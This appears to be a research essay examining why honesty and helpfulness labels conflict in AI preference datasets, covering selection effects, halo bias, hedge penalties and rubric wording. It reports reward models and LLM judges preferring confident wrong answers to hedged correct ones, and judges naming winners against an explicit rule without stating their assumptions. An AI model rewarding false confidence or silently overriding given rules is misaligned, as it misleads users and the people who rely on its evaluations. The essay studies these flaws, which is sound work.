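Honesty and helpfulness are unrelated here, since half of the honest answers are helpful and so are half of the dishonest ones. A developer then discards the 100 answers that are neither honest nor helpful. Half of the honest answers are still helpful, but all the remaining dishonest answers are helpful, because the developer discarded the unhelpful ones. The correlation has fallen from 0 to −0.5, although nobody has mislabelled or rewritten anything.

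The conflict rate changes even more. In the full set, two kinds of pair differ on both honesty and helpfulness. One kind has an answer with both qualities and an answer with neither, so there is no conflict. The conflicting kind has an honest, unhelpful answer and a dishonest, helpful one. There are 10,000 possible pairs of each kind, so the conflict rate is 50%. After the developer discards the answers with neither quality, only the conflicting kind is left and the rate is 100%. Discarding half of those answers would raise the rate to 67%.

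Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in the 1940s. *Why Entanglement?* (Price and Wharton, 2023) gives a simplified version in which a hospital ward admits only people with at least one of two rare viruses. Every patient without virus A must have virus B, so one infection seems to protect against the other. Outside the ward, avoiding one virus doesn't change a person's chance of catching the other.

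Not every filter has this effect. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derived the exact size of the bias for two unrelated yes-or-no qualities. Its direction depends on

$$k_{\text{both}}\,k_{\text{neither}}-k_{\text{honest only}}\,k_{\text{helpful only}}$$

where each k is the share of that type of answer that the filter keeps. In the example above, this is 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the correlation is negative. A filter that keeps 80% of answers with both qualities, 40% of those with one and 20% of those with neither gives 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0, and creates no correlation at all. A filter that mostly keeps the best and worst answers creates a positive one.

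Developers can also create conflicts by the way they pair answers. To get closely matched pairs, they might pair answers whose honesty and helpfulness scores add up to the same total. If one answer then scores higher on honesty, it must score lower on helpfulness by the same amount, so every pair without ties conflicts.

The three answers about the village school show how much the choice of pairs matters. The confident guess scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and the bare "I don't know" scores 1 and 5. Both total 6, so a developer looking for answers with matching totals would pair them and record a conflict. The third answer scores 5 on both qualities, so a developer who paired the best answer with one of the worst would record no conflict. When each quality is scored from 1 to 5, the totals of two conflicting answers can differ by at most three points, so a dataset that kept only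 pairs with wider gaps would have a conflict rate of zero, whatever the model's answers were like.

### How real datasets choose their pairs

This kind of pair selection cannot explain UltraFeedback's 18.1%. Four answers to each of 63,967 prompts make 383,802 possible pairs, and Tsoi and Dönmez divided 383,796 of them between training and validation. They dropped ties before calculating the rate, which probably lowered it. The randomly assigned writing principles may have raised it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* lists "verbalized calibration", or stating how confident one is, as one of these principles, so an answer written to express doubt could be paired with one written to be helpful.

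In HelpSteer, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, and annotators rated each answer separately. This largely prevents selection by pairing, but quality checks cut the dataset from about 41,800 answers to 37,120. If reviewers took a high helpfulness score for an incorrect answer as a sign of carelessness, the checks would have removed conflicts along with errors.

HelpSteer2 has a stricter filter, which removed about 10% of samples because annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. People may be especially likely to disagree about an answer that is pleasant to read but wrong, so this filter could also remove real conflicts. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues think it rose because stronger models wrote the answers. Nearly all of these answers were coherent, which left factual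 accuracy as the main difference between them. The filter may also have contributed to the rise.

The pairs that developers train on can be very different from the full set. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the UltraFeedback method pairs the highest-scoring of four answers with a random one of the other three. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also introduces two methods that select pairs with large predicted gaps in quality, and these matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Conflict is less likely when the gap in overall quality is large, so we should expect all these methods to produce training sets with conflict rates below 18.1%.

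Other methods keep conflicts in the data. *MAPES* (2026) sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the criterion on which the preferred answer leads by most, and discards pairs in which it leads on none. It then drops more pairs to balance the numbers across the criteria, leaving about 22,000 of the original 36,000. Neither step targets conflicts, so a pair whose preferred answer is much more honest but slightly less helpful can stay in the data and help to train a model specialised in honesty.

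BeaverTails is harder to assess because selection, unlike independent error, can push a conflict rate above 50%, and Li and colleagues do not say how the dataset's creators chose its pairs. A simpler explanation is that BeaverTails consists of safety-related questions, and a full answer to a dangerous request is often both more useful to the person asking and more harmful. A dataset of ordinary questions could have a much lower conflict rate with the same judges and model.

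## Do judges confuse the two qualities or penalise honest uncertainty?

Judges make random errors and also systematic ones, which consistently favour the same kind of answer. Systematic errors can push the conflict rate towards or away from 50%. Two of them matter most for honesty and helpfulness. One is the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an answer, or the answer's score on one criterion, affects its scores on others. The other is a penalty on hedges, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that express uncertainty.

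In the village school example, the bare "I don't know" (1 for helpfulness, 5 for honesty) is in pair conflict with the confident guess (4 and 2). If "I don't know" irritates the judge so much that the judge also lowers its honesty score to 1, the guess wins on both criteria and halo hides a real conflict.

The third answer, which explains how to find the date, deserves 5 on both criteria, and comparing it with the guess shows no conflict between them. If the judge takes two points off its helpfulness for admitting ignorance, the guess becomes the more helpful answer and the labels record a false conflict. This happens only if the judge still gives the third answer credit for honesty. A judge who takes hedging as a sign of error might lower both scores, and if both fell below the guess's, the labels would agree again. So we need to know which scores judges lower when they dislike a hedge,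 as well as whether they dislike it.

### How one impression spreads across several scores

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on the halo effect in human ratings from as early as 1920. The effect could distort judgements of fact because, as *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) explains, people are more inclined to believe text that is easy to read. A fluent answer can therefore earn a higher truthfulness score than it deserves.

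Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect by accident, through an attention check. They asked crowdworkers to look for errors in pairs of model outputs, and sometimes replaced an output with one the same model had written for a different prompt. The swapped answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told the crowdworkers to judge factuality regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped answers. They did not report more repetition or refusals, probably because those are easy to see at a glance. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then expect a bad answer to contain errors.

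Language models have a similar problem. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between its four scores were much higher than those between human experts' scores. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same one, and its written explanations brought in qualities it had not been asked to assess. Even GPT-4 confused the qualities when the researchers tested it with 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage only one of them, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting a fact.

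### Separating halo from real agreement

A high correlation between scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the halo effect from real correlation between skills in school essays. Twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills, three times. Each model's average correlation between skill scores was between 0.48 and 0.79, but much of this comes from real differences between strong and weak writers.

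To remove those differences, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument on two essays. The judge gives the first essay 160 for both skills and the second essay 80 for both. Both residuals are +40 on the first essay and −40 on the second, so they rise and fall together. If the judge's errors on the two skills were independent, a high residual for grammar would not help predict the one for argument. A judge's residual halo is the average correlation between its residuals on different skills.

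The twelve models had a mean halo of 0.264, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had a lower pooled figure, 0.148, but they had scored different essays, in English, on different skills. Sunkavalli then had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the raters together. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. On each set, no model had more halo than the human rater with the higher figure.

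Sunkavalli rightly regards the comparison as unresolved, because the same people's scores gave a halo of 0 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the models. When the analysis includes only two people, their general opinion of an essay largely determines its estimated quality, so little is left in the residuals. When it also includes many models, anyone who rates an essay higher than the models do will have high residuals on every skill. Residual halo therefore partly measures disagreement about overall quality, and a judge who is right when the others are wrong will also appear to have a halo. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the models' residual halo, which suggests that much of it comes from giving several scores at once.

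### How much conflict could halo hide?

The essay figures don't carry over to chat answers, but we can calculate what a given amount of halo would do. Suppose a judge's general impression adds the same amount to the honesty score and the helpfulness score, and has nothing to do with how honest or helpful the answer really is. Let ρ be the true correlation between the two qualities, and let h be the variance of the impression divided by the variance of each quality. Then

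$$r_{\text{recorded}}=\frac{\rho+h}{1+h}$$

The table takes h to be 0.5 and uses the bell-curve formula to convert correlations into conflict rates.

| True correlation | True conflict rate | Recorded correlation | Recorded conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 56% | 0.2 | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 0.6 | 30% |

In the first row, two qualities that tend to conflict appear to go together, which independent errors could not cause. The positive correlation of 0.635 between honesty and helpfulness in UltraFeedback is therefore weaker evidence that the two are compatible than it seems. As an illustration, the true correlation would be about 0.45 if h were 0.5, but nobody has measured h for UltraFeedback's judge. Halo could also explain why the errors in HelpSteer's helpfulness and correctness scores were probably not independent.

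### People find fewer errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an answer's tone affects how people judge its facts. They gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, as if they knew the topic well. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

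The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This makes it hard to argue that the crowdworkers were just noticing that cautious answers were worse, although the researchers admit that their own labels may be biased.

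Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Different people gave the two ratings, so this can't come from one judge's overall impression of an answer influencing both. But better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raises quality ratings.

These results suggest that people's dislike of hedging affects their factuality labels, and possibly their quality labels. If it affects both, a confident wrong answer can beat a cautious correct one on both criteria, and the labels will show no conflict.

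*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) found a much larger effect in a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model scored replies, phrased in 30 different ways, to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges would mean a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain statement. Plain statements also scored over three points higher on average than expressions of certainty, so the model did not favour confident language as such.

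The human preference data behind this reward model show only a slight tendency in the same direction. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. These texts also differed in content, so the hedged ones may have been worse. The reward model may have exaggerated this weak pattern, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it had.

### When a hedge makes a right answer lose to a wrong one

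Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones, using questions with known answers. They compared direct answers with the same answers after a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For a reward model that is able to do the task, they argue, the scores should satisfy

$$r(\text{right, direct})\ge r(\text{right, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

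This ranking allows some penalty for hedging a right answer, but not enough to make it lose to a wrong one. Hedged right answers often did lose. The reward models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, reversing the last step in the ranking.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward models. They recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The average difference between the two versions gave them a direction **p** that represents hedging. Before the model calculated its score, they subtracted the part of each activation **h** that lay along this direction:

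$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this change, all five reward models were better at choosing right answers that contained hedges, and they preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer more often. Each model still preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but now preferred hedged answers where it had ranked them incorrectly, so the change did not simply create a bias in favour of hedges. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty on hedging did not seem to help there.

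A second experiment gave less clear results. The researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when the answer was right. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model, but cut it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. Halving the strength of the correction left the second model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. The second model's reaction to stated confidence evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

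Language models prompted to act as judges also penalise hedges, though to very different degrees. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and an answer to check. A hedge shouldn't matter here, because the judge only has to compare the two answers. The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct.

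| Judge | Plain answer | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4-turbo, probably the closest of the five to UltraFeedback's judge, rated hedged answers slightly more favourably here. But when it chose between a right and a wrong answer without a reference, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3% when only the right answer was hedged. A judge that doesn't penalise hedging in one format may therefore still penalise it in another.

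Human judges who were given a reference answer were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). Only nine people took part, and each group of three judged 100 answers. Hosking's crowdworkers had no reference answer and would have had to look up the facts. People may rely on tone mainly when an answer takes effort to check, as it usually does for people labelling preference datasets.

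### Does the verdict change when the right quality changes?

All these experiments test whether a judge ignores something it should ignore. A judge that gave the same verdict to everything would pass them all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether the verdict changes when the relevant quality changes. Its judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, which is close to assessing honesty about uncertainty.

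Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. The verdict should stay the same if the sentence's clauses are reordered, but it should change if "one river basin" becomes "all river basins" or "may" is deleted, because the claim then goes beyond the evidence. Three people judged whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which version had been edited, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect.

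Seven language models graded the claims, and the researchers converted each model's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept the verdict the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. When an edit removed a hedge, the verdict changed just 21% of the time. The most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than 40% of the overstatements. A looser cut-off would catch more of them but produce more false alarms.

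Together with the results from Fein and colleagues, this shows that a hedge can lower an answer's overall score even when it has no bearing on whether the answer is right, and that a judge assessing overclaiming often fails to detect that a hedge has been removed. The two studies used different judges and different tasks, so they don't show both faults in one model. But if UltraFeedback's judge had both, a hedged answer would lose points for helpfulness and gain few for honesty. Many real conflicts would then be recorded as ties on honesty or as wins for the confident answer on both criteria, and the 18.1% would not include them.

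Chen and colleagues also explain why agreement with existing labels might not reveal these faults. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, character patterns and the number of hedges. On four public sets of paired answers, these predictors picked the preferred answer 54.7% to 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. On RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

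A judge could match many of these labels without understanding the answers, so high agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge recognised the quality it was supposed to assess. The labels may still be correct, because a better answer may also be better formatted or more concise.

### Is a hedged answer simply less useful?

A judge could have a fair reason to mark hedged answers down. If a person has to look up the answer anyway, the assistant hasn't saved them much work. A judge who cannot check the facts also has some reason to trust a hedged answer less. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time.

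That reason is weak, however. About three-quarters of the wrong answers in the same study contained no hedge. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed from the wording which was which, we would be correct only 56% of the time. The reason also stops applying once the judge knows whether the answer is right, as in the tests with a reference answer.

The usefulness of a hedge depends on which answers are hedged. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game in which players could rely on an assistant's answer or look it up. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

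Two other versions of the game each included five miscalibrated answers among the first 20. When the assistant sounded sure of five wrong answers, players made the right choice 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the calibrated ones. When it hedged five right answers, they fell to 66% but recovered to 98% later. Needless hedging led to worse choices at the time, so a judge could fairly mark it down, but false confidence had a more lasting effect. Zhou and colleagues chose obscure capital cities that players were unlikely to know, and the effect could be smaller for people who know the subject.

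*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that hedges help when they fall on the model's mistakes. When the researchers used the correct answers to hedge only those mistakes, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%, with no significant change for correct answers. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 29 fell on mistakes and 13 on correct answers. Acceptance of the hedged mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Current models may therefore hedge too inaccurately to provide the full benefit.

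When a judge is assessing correctness, we can detect bias by comparing its scores for the same answer with and without a hedge, because the hedge doesn't change whether the answer is right. But a hedge can affect helpfulness by changing what the user does next, so to detect bias in helpfulness scores we need to compare calibrated hedging, which marks the answers most likely to be wrong, with uncalibrated hedging. Both sets of responses should contain the same answers and the same number of hedges, and the judge must know which answers are right.

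Suppose there are ten answers, five right and five wrong. A fair judge and a biased judge might score them for helpfulness as follows.

| | Fair judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | 4 | 4 |
| Right, hedged | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, hedged | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, direct | 1 | 2 |
| **Average if the five wrong answers are hedged** | **3.0** | **2.5** |
| **Average if the five right answers are hedged** | **2.0** | **2.5** |

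Both judges take a point off a right answer for hedging, so a test using only right answers could not tell them apart. The fair judge rewards hedges that warn the user about mistakes, while the biased judge gives both sets the same average. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested resemble the biased judge, because they preferred wrong answers without a hedge.

But the scores in these experiments combine everything that makes an answer good. To find out whether the bias creates conflicts between honesty and helpfulness, researchers would need a judge to score each quality separately on the same hedged and direct answers. The bias would create false conflicts if hedging a wrong answer lowered its helpfulness score but raised its honesty score, and would hide real ones if hedging lowered both. None of the experiments collected both scores, so we don't yet know which effect is more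 common.

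## How much of the conflict comes from the wording of the rubric?

A judge who takes points off for "I'm not sure" may only be following instructions, because a hedge loses more points under a rubric that rewards pleasing answers than under one that rewards accurate ones. Two teams with different rubrics could therefore get different conflict rates from the same answers and the same faultless judge.

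### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Cui and colleagues defined helpful answers as "useful and correct". Under that definition, a false answer does worse on both helpfulness and truthfulness, so the two labels agree more often than they would if helpfulness meant only user satisfaction.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an answer's appeal has nothing to do with its accuracy, and the two vary equally. The truthfulness score measures accuracy alone. The helpfulness score is a weighted average, with a share *a* for accuracy and the rest for appeal. The correlation between the two scores is then

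$$\rho=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}}$$

and the bell-curve formula turns it into a conflict rate.

| Share of the helpfulness score that rests on accuracy | Correlation with truthfulness | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 37% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 13% |

The answers are the same in every row. Only the definition of helpfulness changes.

UltraFeedback's honesty instructions could instead raise the rate of conflict. Cui and colleagues told some answering models to mark doubt with words such as "I guess" and "perhaps". Suppose GPT-4 rewarded expressed doubt when it scored honesty, and the positive, engaging tone described in the helpfulness instruction when it scored helpfulness. Then, of two answers that state the same fact, the hedged one could score higher on honesty and the other higher on helpfulness. This would happen often with a weak model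 that adds "perhaps" to everything, but rarely with a model that follows the honesty instruction well, because the instruction also calls for confidence on familiar questions.

But these instructions went to the models that wrote the answers, and GPT-4 scored them using separate rubrics. The UltraFeedback paper prints only the instruction-following rubric. The honesty and helpfulness rubrics presumably follow the same definitions, but we can't tell from the paper how much of the 18.1% their wording explains.

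"Honesty" and "truthfulness" are also easy to mix up. Cui and colleagues use "honesty" to mean expressing uncertainty, and "truthfulness" to mean keeping to the facts and the prompt without making anything up. If a later paper swapped these definitions, the conflict rate would hardly change, since Tsoi and Dönmez found 18.1% for honesty and 19.2% for truthfulness. The conclusion about training would change, though, because with repetition under control, honesty rose slightly in their models while truthfulness fell. Comparing "honesty" results across papers that use UltraFeedback therefore requires knowing which definition each paper prints.

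### Criteria without a rule for trading them off

A rubric can define every criterion clearly and still leave open which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, published in November 2026, illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A compares walking with taking the bus. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and permits both weightings below.

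| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Result** | | | **A wins, 0.70 to 0.30** | **B wins, 0.70 to 0.30** |

A judge who picks A here has added a preference that isn't in the rubric. We can check whether a rubric determines a winner by calculating A's lead over B under every weighting the rubric permits. If the lead is always positive, A wins, and if it is always negative, B wins. If the sign depends on the weighting, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

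If the rubric permits any weight on helpfulness from 0.3 to 0.7, either the confident guess about the village school or the bare "I don't know" can score higher.

A missing trade-off rule affects the overall label, which many datasets use for training and which doesn't show whether honesty and helpfulness conflicted. It can't change a conflict rate that researchers calculate from separate labels for the two.

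Cui and colleagues later averaged the four criterion scores because they needed one score per answer to train a reward model. Averaging gives each criterion equal weight, so the weight a quality gets depends on how many criteria the rubric divides it into. UltraFeedback scores truthfulness and honesty separately, so together they get half the weight. If the rubric had combined them into one criterion, they would have got a third.

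### Judges that name a winner anyway

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without stating the extra assumption the choice requires. To measure it, the researchers built 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. Each answer passed or failed five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer passed at least one criterion that the other failed.

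In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which answer had won each criterion, not the answers themselves. Their rule let them name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they had to report any conflict as undecided. The rule explicitly banned majority voting and making up weights for the criteria.

Without step-by-step reasoning, six open-weight models correctly judged every pair that had no conflict. On pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner between 8.9% and 81.1% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order, the models stuck with the same answer in only 577 cases. In all 577, they had picked the answer that won on more criteria, even though the rule banned deciding by majority vote.

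Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the trade-off rule. Three models with reasoning switched on broke it only twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicts, so capable judges can follow such a rule if they have one.

The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. When the rubric left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176, even though its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of all 400, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The output format changed along with the rule, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. The tasks were also artificial and deliberately included many conflicts, so we can't infer from the 29.8% how often this happens in real preference data.

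A further test used 23 pairs of real chat answers from MultiPref. Four people had agreed about each pair's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and their ratings showed a conflict between these criteria. Four reasoning models then judged the pairs in both orders under the explicit rule. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid verdicts, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. These verdicts didn't break the rule, because the models had scored the criteria differently from the people and found no conflict. If UltraFeedback's judge had the same tendency, its labels would contain fewer conflicts than human labels for the same answers. But the sample is small, and some of its conflicts may involve only harmlessness.

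### Twenty-one principles instead of two criteria

A longer and more specific rubric might leave less to the judge. Buyl and colleagues tested how often such a rubric would determine which answer is better, using 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with public input. One principle calls for as much help as possible, while another forbids giving information unless the chatbot is very confident that it is valid. GPT-4o compared two answers on one principle at a time and could reply that neither fitted it better.

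A pair of answers shows consensus if some principles favour one answer and none favour the other, conflict if different principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either.

One of their examples is close to a conflict between honesty and helpfulness. A user asks whether people are still trying to convict Donald Trump of inciting a riot. One answer states flatly that the Justice Department is suing him, and the other asks for a more specific question. GPT-4o judged that the flat statement was more obedient but that the request for clarification better fitted the principle about confidence. The human annotator preferred the request for clarification.

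Buyl and colleagues applied the method to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The 21 principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. Each added principle creates another chance of conflict, but every principle favored neither response in more than half of the pairs.

In closely related data, Li and colleagues found a conflict rate of 53.8% between only two broad criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two results aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues used human labels that always picked a winner, while GPT-4o could decline to choose, and pairs on which it declined every time still count in the total. That difference comes partly from the rubrics, which determine whether a judge may call a tie. Buyl and colleagues expect more specific principles to reduce conflict but increase indifference. Adding principles should instead reduce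 indifference and increase both consensus and conflict.

### When people go against the principles

When there was a consensus among the principles, the human label contradicted it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness label contradicted the consensus in 20.0% of cases, and the safety label in 14.0%.

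Buyl and colleagues seem too harsh in calling all these choices arbitrary. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and the developers of HH-RLHF had largely let them use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither response. An annotator who disagrees with the consensus may have noticed something the principles leave out.

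The biggest weakness is the use of GPT-4o as the oracle. Its overall preferences contradicted the consensus in less than 1% of cases, but the researchers acknowledge that this mainly shows that its judgments are consistent with each other. The preferences of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted the consensus in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF and 6.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

We can use the same formula for two independently wrong labels to estimate the effect of the oracle's mistakes. If GPT-4o's consensus were wrong in 10% of cases, the true rate at which people chose the worse answer would be 23.6% in HH-RLHF instead of 28.9%, and 5.5% in PKU-SafeRLHF instead of 14.4%. The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody checked the oracle's verdicts against human ones in this study.

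The researchers counted how often annotators sided with each principle when principles conflicted. In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness and obedience came near the bottom. The ranking came out this way partly because the developers had collected these pairs to study harmlessness. No principle won every time, so the annotators weren't following a strict order of priority.

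### Does clearer wording help?

If vague wording causes disagreement, rewriting the vague parts of the rubric should make judges agree more, and perhaps make them more accurate. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested for both effects with five model judges from three companies (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026).

An editor model first split each rubric into short clauses. The judges applied every clause to a small set of examples, and the editor then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. The editor never saw any human scores.

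The clearest result came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Rewriting the contested clauses of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting random clauses left it at 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by rank correlation, went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error. On medical conversations and a set of short dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

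Han and Kim argue convincingly that an editor who rewrites a vague clause has to choose one of several possible readings without knowing which one the experts used. The judges then agree on that reading, whether or not it is the right one. For the same reason, rewriting a rubric for honesty could make the judges' conflict rates more consistent without making them more accurate.

Some mistakes come from awkward wording. One criterion for the medical conversations passes an answer only if it does not ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had asked such questions and therefore failed, but then recorded a pass. A criterion such as "does not overstate its confidence" has the same negative form and could lead to the same mistake.

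Rubrics can also leave out conventions that the human raters shared. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters gave learners' essays one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases. None of the three language-model judges in the main comparison did so in more than 4.2%. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. That can't be the full explanation, because Perplexity's Decider, a model that only chooses among fixed options, came close to the raters' accuracy with the same written criteria.

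Better wording also does little good if the judge's verdicts barely depend on it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of medical criteria but left the answers unchanged, so every pass/fail verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and fairly old, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some reversals may have been faulty despite a manual check. Stronger judges probably do better, as the reasoning models did with the trade-off rule.

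### Scoring criteria separately or together

Besides the rubric's wording, it matters whether judges score all the criteria together or one at a time. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the residual halo effect in essay scores, so joint scoring probably makes qualities look more compatible than they are. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

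Scoring each criterion in a separate call doesn't fix every problem with the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares scoring criteria separately and together on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks, and reaches the same main conclusions with both methods. On all seven panels with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels under either method. A judge that misapplies "honest" when it scores criteria together will probably misapply it in a separate call too.

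UltraFeedback seems to combine the two approaches. Its published scoring template covers only instruction-following, which suggests that GPT-4 scored each criterion in a separate call, although it saw all four answers together. Scoring the criteria separately should have limited the halo effect somewhat. Cui and colleagues also collected a single overall score for each answer. A reward model that used the average of the criterion scores predicted human preferences in 71.0% of cases across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for one that used the overall scores. This small advantage may not come from the separate criteria, because GPT-4 gave each overall score without seeing the other answers.

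### How well do criterion scores explain the overall verdict?

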